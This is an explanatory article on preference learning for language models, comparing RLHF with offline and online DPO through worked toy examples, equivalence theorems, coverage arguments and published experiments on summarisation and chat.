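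Even then, a reward model might benefit more from the extra comparisons than a policy can. In a maze example from Swamy and colleagues, a reward model can learn what counts as success from comparisons in which a route that reaches the goal without crossing a wall is preferred to one that doesn't. A policy has to pick the right direction in every cell, so it needs comparisons that show which direction is best in each one.

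To test whether broad data explained their results on summarisation, Swamy and colleagues built a narrow dataset. The starting policy wrote all the summaries, and GPT-4o picked the winners. With this dataset, online DPO from the starting policy did only about as well as offline DPO, whereas it had done better with the original, more varied dataset. But a round of online DPO still improved the policy that offline DPO had produced. Broad data may explain part of the original advantage, but it can't explain that further improvement.

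### Knowledge from pretraining

A reward model also keeps some of what its starting language model learned from an enormous amount of human writing. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. Each model scored every possible one-word reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom".

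Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. They compared how highly each model ranked words about relationships and words about individual achievement. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the models stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Reducing it substantially took around 100,000 comparisons. Even that many didn't close the gap between either model and a reward model built on Qwen, a third family of language models.

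A reward model's scores therefore don't come only from the preference dataset. The rest of what shapes them may not be information about people, since two models with opposite leanings can't both match the preferences of the same population. But much of what pretraining provides is clearly useful. A network that couldn't distinguish a festival from a beach would learn little from a labeller's choice between two summaries of the man's date.

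If W is the starting network, the full limit is

I(θ; π) ≤ I(θ; W, D) = I(θ; W) + I(θ; D | W)

This limit is the same for both routes if both start from W. It is higher for online training if the reward model starts from a larger or different network, because that network's pretraining is an outside source of information, much like Guo and colleagues' AI judge.

In their main comparison, Swamy and colleagues started the reward model and the DPO policy from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) and trained them on the same preference data, so the reward model had no outside information that the policy lacked. The policy also starts with the same inherited leanings as the reward model. Christian and colleagues found the same split in the word probabilities of the original Gemma and Llama models as in the reward models. Pretraining can therefore explain an advantage for online training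 only if fitting a reward model makes better use of the shared checkpoint than fitting a policy does.

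## When do a reward model plus reinforcement learning and direct training give the same policy?

Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and direct training on the same comparisons produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same rewards and training finds the best fit for each. Under these conditions, fitting a reward model from a shared checkpoint has no advantage over fitting a policy from it. In practice, the two methods can produce different policies when any of the proof's assumptions fails.

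### Three summaries, two routes

Suppose the beach post has only three possible summaries, B, A and C, with hidden rewards of ln 4, ln 2 and 0 (about 1.39, 0.69 and 0). Since σ(r₁ − r₂) equals e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂), the Bradley-Terry model gives these preference probabilities:

- B over A: 4 / (4 + 2) = 2/3
- A over C: 2 / (2 + 1) = 2/3
- B over C: 4 / (4 + 1) = 4/5

Suppose also that people compare each pair 300 times and their choices split in exactly these proportions. For simplicity, we leave out the reference policy for now and have reinforcement learning maximise the average reward plus the policy's entropy (in natural logarithms). This amounts to a KL penalty with β = 1 and a reference policy that writes every summary equally often.

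RLHF first fits the reward model. A predicted probability of 2/3 requires a reward gap of ln 2, and 4/5 requires a gap of ln 4. Two gaps of ln 2 add up to ln 4, so rewards of ln 4 for B, ln 2 for A and 0 for C fit all 900 comparisons as well as any model could. The best policy for these rewards writes each summary in proportion to e^reward, or 4 : 2 : 1, so it writes B 4/7 of the time, A 2/7 and C 1/7.

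Direct training uses the policy's own log-probabilities as scores, so the predicted chance that people choose B over A is π(B) / (π(B) + π(A)). To match the data, the policy must write B twice as often as A and four times as often as C. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, they are again 4/7 for B, 2/7 for A and 1/7 for C.

### Why the detour ends in the same place

Swamy and colleagues describe both stages of RLHF as projections, where each stage finds the member of a family closest to some target. They measure closeness with the KL divergence, which depends on the order of its arguments because it averages over the first.

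Fitting a reward model with the usual loss minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(data ‖ model), because the loss and the divergence differ only by a constant. If people choose B over A two-thirds of the time, the divergence on that pair is 0.057 for a model that predicts 1/2 and 0 for one that predicts 2/3.

Reinforcement learning minimises a reverse KL, KL(policy ‖ target), where the target is the distribution e^r / Z. Writing it out gives

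KL(π ‖ target) = log Z − (average reward + entropy)

Z doesn't depend on the policy, so maximising reward plus entropy is the same as minimising this divergence. In the example, the maximum is log Z = ln 7, or 1.95, which the policy 4/7, 2/7, 1/7 achieves. A policy that writes all three summaries equally often achieves 1.79, 0.15 short of the maximum, and one that always writes B achieves 1.39, 0.56 short. This stage normally uses on-policy sampling because the average is over the policy's own completions.

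Now suppose the families match, so that the functions the reward model can represent are exactly the log-probabilities of the policies the policy network can represent. (The scores ln 4, ln 2 and 0 meet this definition once we subtract ln 7 from each, which changes no preference.) The rest of the proof takes three steps:

1. The reward model and the directly trained policy minimise the same loss over the same set of functions. The best reward model therefore scores each completion with its log-probability under the directly trained policy.
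2. Raising e to these scores gives back that policy's probabilities, which already add up to 1. The target for reinforcement learning is therefore the directly trained policy itself.
3. The policy family contains this target, so the closest policy to it is the target, at a divergence of zero.

The theorem assumes exact optimisation at every stage, matching families and no reference policy. It holds even if the labels are wrong or few. If people had split evenly between B and A, no set of rewards would fit all three proportions, but both routes would still produce the same compromise.

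The dataset doesn't need to cover every completion either. In their ICLR 2026 submission, Swamy and colleagues state the result for sets of solutions, because several policies often fit incomplete data equally well. If people compare only B with A, any policy that writes B twice as often as A fits perfectly, even one that writes C 97% of the time. The two routes then have the same set of solutions, but the theorem doesn't determine which one a particular training run will reach. The theorem also assumes exact optimisation, which is awkward for real datasets, where most pairs have a single label. A flexible enough model could keep reducing its loss on such a pair forever by widening the gap between the two scores.

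### Putting the reference policy back

Suppose the reference policy writes B 10% of the time, A 10% and C 80%, and β is still 1. RLHF multiplies these probabilities by 4, 2 and 1 and rescales them, which gives 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7. DPO arrives at the same policy because its implicit rewards depend on the ratio of the trained policy's probabilities to the reference policy's. Those ratios are 2.86, 1.43 and 0.71, which are again in the proportion 4 : 2 : 1.

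The policy still writes C most often, although people like it least, because the penalty for moving away from the reference policy outweighs the difference in reward. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) claims that the equivalence fails in such cases, but by the paper's own formulas the best RLHF policy still reproduces the Bradley-Terry probabilities that DPO fits.

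Swamy and colleagues also assume realizability, meaning that the policy family contains both the policy that minimizes the DPO loss among all possible policies and the one that minimizes the same loss without a reference policy. They need this assumption because a limited network might be able to represent two policies but not their product. With matching families, the reward model learns the log-probabilities of the policy with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, while DPO has to find a policy proportional to the product of those probabilities and the reference policy's.

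Yet online DPO beat offline DPO in Swamy and colleagues' shared-checkpoint comparison, so at least one of the idealised assumptions must fail in practice.

### Samples that cancel out

Swamy and colleagues also prove an equivalence for self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), a method from Chen and colleagues (2024) that learns from human-written answers without preference labels. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning raises the log-probability of each human-written answer. SPIN pairs each of these answers with a sample from the current policy, then trains on the pair as if someone had preferred the human's answer.

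In the linear version that Swamy and colleagues analyse, each update raises the log-probability of the human's answer and lowers that of an answer sampled from the policy, always with the same weight. On average, the lowering has no effect. Suppose the policy writes B 80% of the time and A 20%. The network computes B's probability from a raw score. Lowering the log-probability of a sampled B reduces this score by 0.2 units, while lowering that of a sampled A increases it by 0.8. The average change is therefore 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. The same cancellation happens in any policy network, because the probabilities of all completions always add up to 1.

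Linear SPIN therefore has the same expected gradient as supervised fine-tuning, and its on-policy samples add only noise. This holds without assuming matching families or realizability. It doesn't extend to losses like DPO's, which weight pairs by how well the policy already separates them, so the gradient terms from on-policy samples need not cancel in expectation.

### When a network cannot represent its target

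*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) keeps the assumption of exact optimisation and adds unlimited comparisons, but drops the assumption that the networks can represent their targets. The reward model's target is the true reward, and the policy's target is the best possible policy for that reward. Each network either can or cannot represent its target, which gives four cases. In each case, the paper compares the two routes by the true average reward minus the KL penalty.

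| | True reward realizable | True reward not realizable |
|---|---|---|
| **Best policy realizable** | Both routes reach the best policy | DPO does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| **Best policy not realizable** | RLHF does at least as well, and sometimes better | Equal if the families match, otherwise either can win |

The reward model family and the policy family don't have to match if the first contains the true reward and the second contains the best policy. With unlimited data, the reward model then recovers the true reward, and reinforcement learning on that reward gives the same best policy that DPO recovers directly.

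For the other cases, Shi and colleagues construct small examples with three completions, which we can picture as summaries in three styles. People like a formal summary and a casual one equally, with a reward of 12 each, and dislike a clumsy mixture, with a reward of 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and β is 1. A restricted network has only one adjustable parameter, which controls formality. Increasing it makes the formal summary more likely and the casual one less likely, and the mixture's probability always lies between theirs.

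#### A restricted policy

Suppose the policy has only the dial, while the reward model is unrestricted. RLHF learns the true rewards and then looks for the best setting of the dial. No setting makes both good summaries likely and the mixture rare, so the best choice is to commit to one style. In the version Shi and colleagues analyse, the dial stops when one style is about 55 times as likely as the other. At that point, the policy writes the formal summary 87% of the time, the mixture 12% and the casual summary 2%, and scores 9.9 on the true objective. (Committing to casual would do equally well.)

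DPO leaves the dial in the middle and scores only 8. Turning the dial towards formal would correctly predict that people prefer the formal summary to the mixture, but wrongly predict that they prefer the mixture to the casual summary and the formal summary to the casual one. The errors balance when the dial is in the middle, however large the rewards are.

The comparisons contain everything needed to find the better policy, and RLHF finds it from the same data. DPO fails because it trains the policy so that its implicit rewards best predict people's choices, while reinforcement learning trains the policy to earn the most reward. A restricted network may not be able to do both equally well.

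Shi and colleagues show that online DPO also stays in the middle in this example, even with new labels and a sampling scheme designed to bring its updates close to RLHF's.

According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025), the way developers choose pairs can make DPO's policy worse. If DPO can't represent the true reward, it gives more weight to the pairs people compared more often. Suppose the formal summary has a reward of 2, the casual one 3 and the mixture 1, and nearly all the comparisons are between the formal summary and the mixture. DPO turns the dial towards formal to fit those comparisons, which makes the casual summary less likely, although it is the best of the three. With β = 1, training lowers the average reward from 2 to about 1.85.

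#### A restricted reward model

Suppose instead that the reward model has only the dial and the policy is unrestricted. The reward model must then give the mixture a score halfway between those of the other two summaries. Fitting it to the comparisons leads to the same stalemate as before, so all three summaries get the same score.

The data processing inequality allows a reward model to lose information from the comparisons, and here it loses all of it. People almost always reject the mixture, but the reward model gives all three kinds of summary the same score, as it would if people had strongly preferred the mixture to the other two. Reinforcement learning on this constant reward returns the reference policy, which writes the mixture a third of the time. Sampling more summaries from the policy adds no information, because they all get the same score. DPO with an unrestricted policy learns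 to write formal and casual summaries about half the time each and scores 11.6, compared with 8 for RLHF.

#### Both restricted

Even if neither target is realizable, the two routes give the same policy as long as the reward family consists of exactly the implicit rewards that DPO can express with the given reference policy. Both fits then produce the same reward function, and DPO's policy is already the best one for its own implicit reward.

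If the families don't match, RLHF can outperform DPO by luck even with a bad reward model. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the good summaries have a reward of 1 and β is 0.1. The only available reward function wrongly scores formal above the mixture and the mixture above casual. RLHF therefore favours the formal summary, which happens to reduce the mixture's share from 33% to 24%. RLHF scores 0.729 on the true objective, and DPO scores 0.667.

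### How online DPO can beat both

Shi and colleagues also show that online DPO can do better than both RLHF and offline DPO when the families match but neither target is realizable. Suppose both networks have only the dial, and the rewards are 24 for the formal summary, 12 for the casual one and 0 for the mixture. Offline DPO gives equal weight to each pair. Turning the dial towards formal puts the casual summary below the mixture, so the comparisons between those two move the dial away from formal. Offline DPO and RLHF give the same policy, which writes the formal summary 59% of the time.

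With online DPO, the comparisons that move the dial back become rarer as the policy writes the casual summary less often. The dial moves to its limit, and the policy writes the formal summary 87% of the time. Its score on the true objective rises from about 15.6 to 20.3. On-policy sampling helps because it concentrates a limited network's accuracy on the completions that the policy writes.

In this proof, Shi and colleagues compute fresh labels for each new pair from people's true preference probabilities. If they instead imputed labels from the reward model's own probabilities, the advantage would disappear. The reward model has the same limitations as offline DPO's policy, which already predicts those probabilities exactly, so training the policy on more such labels would not change it on average.

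The result is different if the completion with the higher score is always labelled as preferred, as in Swamy and colleagues' version of online DPO. Such labels would push the dial to its limit here, just as fresh labels do. They contain no information about people that the reward model lacks, but they overstate its confidence. This happens to help because the restricted reward model underestimates how much better the formal summary is.

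### Tests on GPT-2

Shi and colleagues tested the four cases with GPT-2-large, a 2019 language model with 774 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety and helpfulness of answers, and then trained it on 10,000 prompts. For the true rewards, they used scores from an existing harmlessness reward model instead of human judgments. They ran each experiment three times.

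In the strong reward condition, RLHF used the true scores directly. In the weak one, it used scores from a copy of the starting model in which only the last block of layers and the output layer were trained. The strong policy was trained in full, while the weak policy had the first half of its blocks frozen. RLHF was compared with online DPO, which labeled each new pair using the true scores.

As the theory predicts, RLHF did better with a strong reward model and a weak policy, and online DPO did better with a weak reward model and a strong policy. When both were weak, RLHF did worse, which Shi and colleagues attribute to a particularly weak reward model.

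When both were strong, RLHF's advantage over online DPO grew as the reward multiplier rose from 0.4 to 1 to 4. The two methods have the same ideal solution in this case, but DPO's loss depends on preference probabilities, which hardly change once the reward gap is large. Doubling the gap from 5 to 10, for example, only raises the probability from 99.3% to 99.995%. Large rewards can therefore slow online DPO's progress and make its updates differ from RLHF's.

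These experiments are weak evidence about what can be learned from a fixed preference dataset. In the weak reward conditions, online DPO received accurate fresh labels while RLHF had only the weak model's scores, so better labels could explain online DPO's win. In the strong reward conditions, RLHF didn't have to learn a reward model from comparisons. Freezing layers also makes a network less flexible, but doesn't establish that the network can't reach its target.

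Shi and colleagues expect a restricted policy to be the more common problem in practice, because at every token a policy has to account for how the rest of the text might turn out. They also construct a task in which both targets are realizable but a reward model needs fewer comparisons than DPO. They explain larger published studies the same way, attributing RLHF's wins to good reward models and DPO's win over PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments to a weak one. But they offer this explanation for results that were already known, and without an independent measure of each reward model's quality, it could fit almost any result.

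## Does on-policy training still win when the human labels are held fixed?

On-policy training mostly still wins when the human labels are held fixed, although the cleanest evidence comes from small models that summarise Reddit posts. Shi and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments don't answer this question, because their online DPO received accurate new labels. A fair test has to start on-policy and offline training from the same human comparisons and use a model fitted to those comparisons to judge every new sample.

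### A test with simulated labellers

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, with a model in place of people. They trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters on real human comparisons, used it to relabel every pair in the dataset, and treated its judgements as the truth. For offline training, they fitted a policy with 770 million parameters directly to the new labels. For online training, they fitted a second preference model of the same size to the same labels and used it to judge the policy's own samples. The labels on those samples were therefore imputed by the second model. They used the golden model again only at the end, to compare each policy's answers with those of a fixed opponent.

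Both routes used the same loss, identity preference optimization (IPO). It resembles DPO's loss but is lowest at a fixed gap between the two log-ratios, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. A policy can score better simply by moving further from the starting model, so Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from it.

The comparison used four public datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and open-ended chat. With both online and offline training, the win rate rose at first and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. At a given divergence, the online policies generally won more often than the offline ones, and their best win rates were higher on all four datasets. The advantage was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two.

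Tang and colleagues then tested one possible explanation for the gap, that the online policy was trained on more varied text. They saved every pair that an online run had generated, with its imputed label, and trained a new policy on those pairs in random order. Training on them in the original order would have reproduced the online run exactly. In random order, they produced a policy little better than one from ordinary offline training.

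The two runs used the same prompts, completions and labels, so the difference must come from when each pair was used, not from extra information about people in the labels. In the original order, each pair came from the policy at that training step. Shuffling the pairs slightly did no harm, which suggests that the samples only need to be roughly up to date.

This result has exceptions. On the chat dataset, training on the shuffled pairs nearly matched online training. It matched online training when Tang and colleagues replaced the IPO loss with plain imitation of the better answer in each pair. Enlarging the policy to as many as 11 billion parameters brought training on the shuffled pairs closer to online training on two of three datasets. Ordinary offline training also got closer as the policy grew, but more slowly.

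Better answers in the dataset didn't close the gap between offline and online training. Tang and colleagues generated pairs from the finished online policy, which wrote much better answers than the starting model, and labelled them with the golden model. Although these labels were fresh and accurate, offline training on them improved only slightly on the starting policy. Pairs with at least one answer from the starting policy worked better. Offline training seems to need examples close to what the policy already writes.

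The online policies wrote better answers even though they were worse at predicting preferences. Used as classifiers, the offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while the online policies did no better than chance.

Tang and colleagues conclude that on-policy sampling is itself essential, but their experiments support only the narrower claim that it matters which policy generated the training pairs and when. The experiments don't identify the mechanism. The simulated labeller may also have made the task easier than learning from human labels, since a small preference model can probably imitate a larger model of the same type more easily than it can imitate people.

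### One loss, one checkpoint and one set of human choices

Swamy and colleagues used human labels, taking the Reddit posts and comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues. They first trained 1.4- and 2.8-billion-parameter models from Pythia, a family of open language models, to imitate human-written summaries. They then trained an offline DPO policy and a reward model from each resulting checkpoint, both with one pass through the same set of about 92,900 comparisons.

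For online DPO, the policy generated all 25 summaries of each post before training began, and the reward model picked the pairs from these. "Online" here therefore means a single round of samples from the initial policy, whereas Tang and colleagues kept sampling as the policy changed.

They also sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which raises each token's probability to the tenth power and rescales the results. If two tokens had probabilities of 60% and 40%, they now have 98% and 2%. The 25 summaries are therefore close variations on what the policy was already most likely to produce.

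The online and offline runs used the same DPO loss and settings. Swamy and colleagues had tuned those settings at length for offline DPO, which scored well above earlier published results, so a poorly tuned baseline can't explain the gap. GPT-4o compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones on 600 posts. The win rates below are averages over three training runs.

| Policy | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
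|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes through the data | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO from the starting checkpoint | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Starting from the same checkpoint, online DPO beat offline DPO by 6.4 points with the smaller model and 5.9 with the larger one. A win rate measured on 600 posts has a standard error of about 2 points, so leads this large in both models are unlikely to be due to chance. The 1.4-point difference between the two online policies at 2.8 billion parameters could easily be noise.

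The last row is the most surprising. Offline DPO had already trained on all the comparisons, yet a reward model fitted to those same comparisons raised the smaller policy's win rate from 49.7% to 59.3%. Presumably the reward model retained information from the comparisons that the DPO policy had lost or had not used to write better summaries.

### Training length, the judge and the size of the dataset

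Extra training doesn't account for the lead. Online DPO from the starting checkpoint took the same number of gradient steps as one pass of offline DPO. Online DPO from the offline policy took as many in total as two passes, and it finished 7.1 points ahead of them. (Swamy and colleagues give no two-pass result for the larger model.)

The experiment holds the labels and the number of gradient steps fixed, but the online runs use much more computation for sampling. Generating 25 summaries for each of 92,900 rows produces about 2.3 million summaries, and the reward model has to score them all. Offline DPO requires neither the sampling nor the scoring.

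GPT-4o might also have a bias that happens to favour online training. To rule this out, Swamy and colleagues used no outside judge and calculated the objective that both routes are supposed to optimise, which combines the policy's fit to the recorded human choices with its KL divergence from the reference policy. A round of online DPO after offline DPO improved this objective too, but the improvement could have come from either term. Tang and colleagues' online policies were worse than their offline ones at predicting the recorded choices, so it may have come from a smaller divergence.

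Swamy and colleagues also repeated the comparison on smaller and smaller fractions of the dataset, and online DPO stayed 10 to 12 points ahead throughout. This lead is larger than in the main experiment, so its steadiness is more informative than its exact size. Wherever more human labels still improve both methods, a steady lead means that online DPO needs fewer of them to reach a given win rate. Swamy and colleagues expect the lead to disappear with unlimited labels, but it showed no sign of shrinking in the data they had.

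### Completions that nobody compared

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) attributes part of the gap to completions missing from the dataset. DPO's loss doesn't directly limit how probable these completions become.

Suppose people have compared only summaries B and A of the beach post, and nobody has judged C, a rambling summary that gets the story wrong. The reference policy writes B and A 49.5% of the time each and C 1% of the time. People choose B over A 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1, and β is also 1. Two very different policies fit these comparisons perfectly:

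| | B | A | C | Predicted preference for B over A | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious policy | 72.4% | 26.6% | 1% | 73% | 0.11 |
| Drifting policy | 7.3% | 2.7% | 90% | 73% | 3.83 |

DPO's loss is the same for both policies. Under RLHF, a policy that starts writing C often will also produce it in its training samples, where the KL penalty applies. If the policy writes C 90% of the time, the penalty for each sample of C is ln(0.90 / 0.01), or 4.5 points. The drifting policy would be the best choice under RLHF only if the reward model scored C about 7.4 points above A.

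This is compatible with the theorem that both routes have the same set of solutions. The comparisons don't determine the reward model's score for C either, so some reward model fits them perfectly and still favours the drifting policy. But that model would have to give C an extreme score, which Song and colleagues rule out by assuming that rewards have a fixed upper limit.

Their theorems concern coverage, meaning how well the source of the data covers the completions that a policy might write. They assume that the reference policy wrote the dataset. Global coverage requires some number K such that, for every possible policy π and every completion,

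π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ K

A preference dataset has global coverage if it covers the responses that any policy might produce, and local coverage if it covers those of policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to be sure of reaching the best policy, while RLHF needs only local coverage because its KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference. Without global coverage, a policy trained with DPO can have an infinite KL divergence from the reference.

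Global coverage is easy to achieve when there are only three possible summaries. A policy that always wrote C would write it 100 times as often as the reference policy does, so K = 100 is enough, and C would eventually appear in the comparisons. But with real text, there are countless completions that the reference policy would almost never write and that no dataset of practical size would contain.

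Song and colleagues used this idea to build hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which applies DPO's loss to the dataset and adds a KL penalty measured on samples from the current policy. These samples have no labels, fresh or imputed. HyPO still had a higher win rate than DPO on Reddit summarisation, with a smaller divergence from the reference policy, and it also did better on general chat benchmarks. On-policy samples can therefore help without adding any preference judgements, because they show where the policy has put its probability and the KL penalty uses them to pull it back towards the reference policy.

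Song and colleagues show that moving probability to unseen completions is desirable when the network generalises well. If both summaries in a pair are mediocre, for example, such a network may shift probability from both of them to a better summary that nobody wrote. A policy that stored a separate probability for every completion couldn't generalise from the comparisons, so DPO could raise the probability of bad completions instead.

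### How much of the gap coverage explains

Swamy and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the coverage paper, accept that poor coverage contributes to the gap but argue that it can't be the only cause. Their most direct evidence is that DPO with an added KL penalty, as in HyPO, still falls short of full online training. They also point to SimPO, an offline method that does well on several benchmarks without a reference policy, and to tasks where online methods do better even though staying close to the reference policy hardly matters.

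Their remaining argument is weaker. They note that the online and offline runs in the main experiment used the same regulariser, which pulls the trained policy towards the reference policy. But in DPO this pull is part of the loss, so it acts only on the completions in the training pairs. Replacing the original pairs with on-policy samples therefore applies the pull to completions that the policy generates, and the coverage explanation would predict an improvement from that change alone.

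Tang and colleagues' shuffled pairs are also evidence against coverage as a complete explanation. The pairs included everything the online policy wrote during training, but in most cases training on them in shuffled order didn't produce an equally good policy. However, a policy that sees the pairs in a different order changes differently during training, and it may drift towards completions that the online policy never wrote.

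### Do reward models gain more from varied data?

The win rates from Swamy and colleagues' narrow dataset, which contained only the starting policy's own summaries, show how much varied data could matter. With the 1.4-billion-parameter model, offline DPO won 56.8% of the time, online DPO from the starting checkpoint 58.8%, and online DPO from the offline policy 65.2%. (GPT-4o both labelled the training pairs and judged the results, which probably explains why all three figures are higher than before.)

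Online DPO's lead over offline DPO from the starting checkpoint shrank from 6.4 points to 2.0. Swamy and colleagues expected this, because online DPO here only relabels the same policy's samples, using a reward model in place of GPT-4o. Most of the gap closed once offline DPO was training on samples from its own starting policy, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding that offline training works best on pairs close to the starting policy.

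Online DPO after offline DPO added 8.4 points with the narrow dataset, close to the 9.6 points it added with the original one. A second pass of offline training accounted for only 2.5 points in the original experiment. After offline training, the policy writes different summaries, and a new round of sampling provides pairs that match them.

### Later replications and exceptions

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) found that online DPO performed about as well as GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each sample's reward with the average for the same prompt, and that both clearly beat offline DPO. A semi-online version, which updates the sampling model only occasionally, came close to the fully online methods. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' result that light shuffling does no harm, and it helps explain why a single batch of samples was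 enough for Swamy and colleagues. The overall pattern was the same for tasks with and without checkable answers, but correctness checks can supply fresh labels for the checkable tasks, so those tasks don't hold the labels fixed.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) report the main exception in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*. They trained three models with DPO, either on existing answers from the public UltraFeedback dataset or on each model's own samples. An existing preference model, PairRM, labelled both kinds of pair. The figures are length-adjusted win rates against reference answers on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark after one round of training.

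| Model | Before training | Existing answers | Own samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Llama-3 improved most with on-policy samples, but Zephyr improved more with existing answers, and Phi-2 got slightly worse when it trained on its own samples. PairRM judged the new samples directly, which gave on-policy training more outside information about preferences than the experiments with imputed labels allow. On-policy training can therefore do worse than training on existing answers even with this extra information.

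The order of training mattered a great deal for Zephyr. It reached 33.3% after a round on existing answers followed by a round on its own samples, but only about 22% when the order was reversed. Two rounds on existing answers brought it to 23.8%.

Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages, in which a model first needs varied examples to learn what the judge likes and later needs high-quality examples to refine what it already does. A simpler explanation is that a weak model rarely writes a good answer, so ranking its samples mostly distinguishes bad answers from worse ones. Existing answers can give it information about how to answer that neither the labels nor its own samples provide.

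Zhao and colleagues similarly describe online preference training as mainly reshaping what a model already does, and as limited by what the model produces. Swamy and colleagues' models had already learned to write passable summaries, which may be one reason on-policy sampling worked well from the start.

*OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents an apparent exception on a harder task, answering questions through long web searches. Its 8-billion-parameter agent, trained without online reinforcement learning, scored 26.6 on a Chinese-language search benchmark. WebSailor-32B, a much larger agent that had some online training, scored 25.5. But WebExplorer, an online-trained agent with 8 billion parameters, scored 31.8, and online training raised a newer version of WebSailor from 28.3 to 44.1.

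These systems learned from different data, so comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of on-policy sampling. OffSeeker is also only partly offline. Its preference pairs came from its own attempts after an initial round of imitation, and a stronger language model scored them, which added new labels. Swamy and colleagues would call a single batch of such pairs online DPO. Zhou and colleagues avoided only repeated sampling during training, which is expensive for search agents. In their trial, 50 steps of online training cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes.

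On-policy training has also done well with image generators. In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) used an on-policy method that outperformed existing preference-based methods on two versions of Stable Diffusion. They changed the loss as well as the source of the samples, so the result is only weak evidence that on-policy sampling helps.

### Larger models and longer tasks

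The best-controlled experiment with human labels used models of at most 2.8 billion parameters and summaries of at most 53 tokens. On-policy training's lead was nearly as large at 2.8 billion parameters as at 1.4 billion, but two nearby sizes can't establish a trend. Tang and colleagues tested policies of up to 11 billion parameters and found that the gap narrowed slowly as the policies grew, but they used simulated labels and kept the preference model at 770 million parameters. Current leading models are far more capable than any of these.

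The advantage of on-policy training also depends on the task. Tang and colleagues found a smaller advantage on chat and harmlessness, and Swamy and colleagues found that it nearly disappeared when they changed the summarisation task to make judging an answer about as hard as writing one. They expect a larger advantage on tasks that require long-range planning, such as extended conversations or work by AI agents. OffSeeker's web searches are tasks of this kind, but a proper test would have to give an online and an offline agent the same starting model and the same labels.

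## Can redundant samples make learning cheaper to compute?

Extra samples can greatly reduce the computation needed for learning even if they add no information, but the theorems that prove this don't cover samples that a learner labels for itself. Online DPO beat offline DPO on the same human labels, so its advantage might be computational.

Swamy and colleagues consider this explanation and illustrate it with a Sudoku. If the printed clues already allow only one solution, another clue adds no information about it. A person still finishes sooner with the extra clue, because it eliminates options that would otherwise take several steps of reasoning to rule out. Imputed labels are redundant in the same sense, so perhaps they help in the same way.

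### Samples and time as separate resources

Learning theorists count examples and computing steps separately. The sample complexity of a problem is the number of labelled examples that a learner with unlimited time needs to get within some error ε of the best available rule. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps is not efficient, and needs about 10^30 steps when n is 100.

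In *Using More Data to Speed-up Training Time*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Tromer (2012) ask how the shortest possible running time changes with the number of examples. Extra examples can't do much harm, because a learner can ignore them, and for some problems they greatly reduce the running time. Such problems have a computational-statistical gap, a range of sample sizes at which the examples determine a good answer but no efficient algorithm for finding it is known or believed to exist.

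### Searching a larger class because it is easier

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues begin with an example from Pitt and Valiant (1988). Suppose a labeller marks single summaries as acceptable or not, using a fixed rule about n yes-or-no features:

(short and accurate) or (mentions the date and mentions the beach) or (funny and polite)

This is a 3-term DNF formula, which is three terms joined by "or", each made of features or their negations joined by "and". Each of the n features can appear, appear negated or be absent in each term, so there are at most 27ⁿ such formulas. Specifying one takes about 475 bits when n is 100. About n/ε examples are therefore enough to determine a formula that is wrong at most a fraction ε of the time.

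Finding a formula of this form that fits the examples is NP-hard. An efficient method for doing so would give efficient methods for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

Rewriting the rule avoids this problem. Each clause in the new version takes one feature from each term and joins the three with "or", as in "short or mentions the date or funny". There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such clauses, and a summary satisfies the original rule exactly when it satisfies all eight. A list of such clauses joined by "and" is a 3-CNF formula. Every 3-term DNF formula can be rewritten this way, but most 3-CNF formulas have no 3-term DNF equivalent, so the class of 3-CNF formulas is much larger.

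It is also easy to search. The learner starts with every possible clause and deletes any clause that an acceptable summary violates. It never deletes a clause of the true rule, so it never accepts a bad summary. At first it rejects many good ones because it still has thousands of surplus clauses, but each new acceptable summary removes some of them.

Saving computation this way requires more examples. With 100 features and their negations, there are up to 200³ = 8 million possible clauses, and the learner has to use the examples to determine which ones belong. The standard bound on the number of examples rises from about n/ε to about n³/ε.

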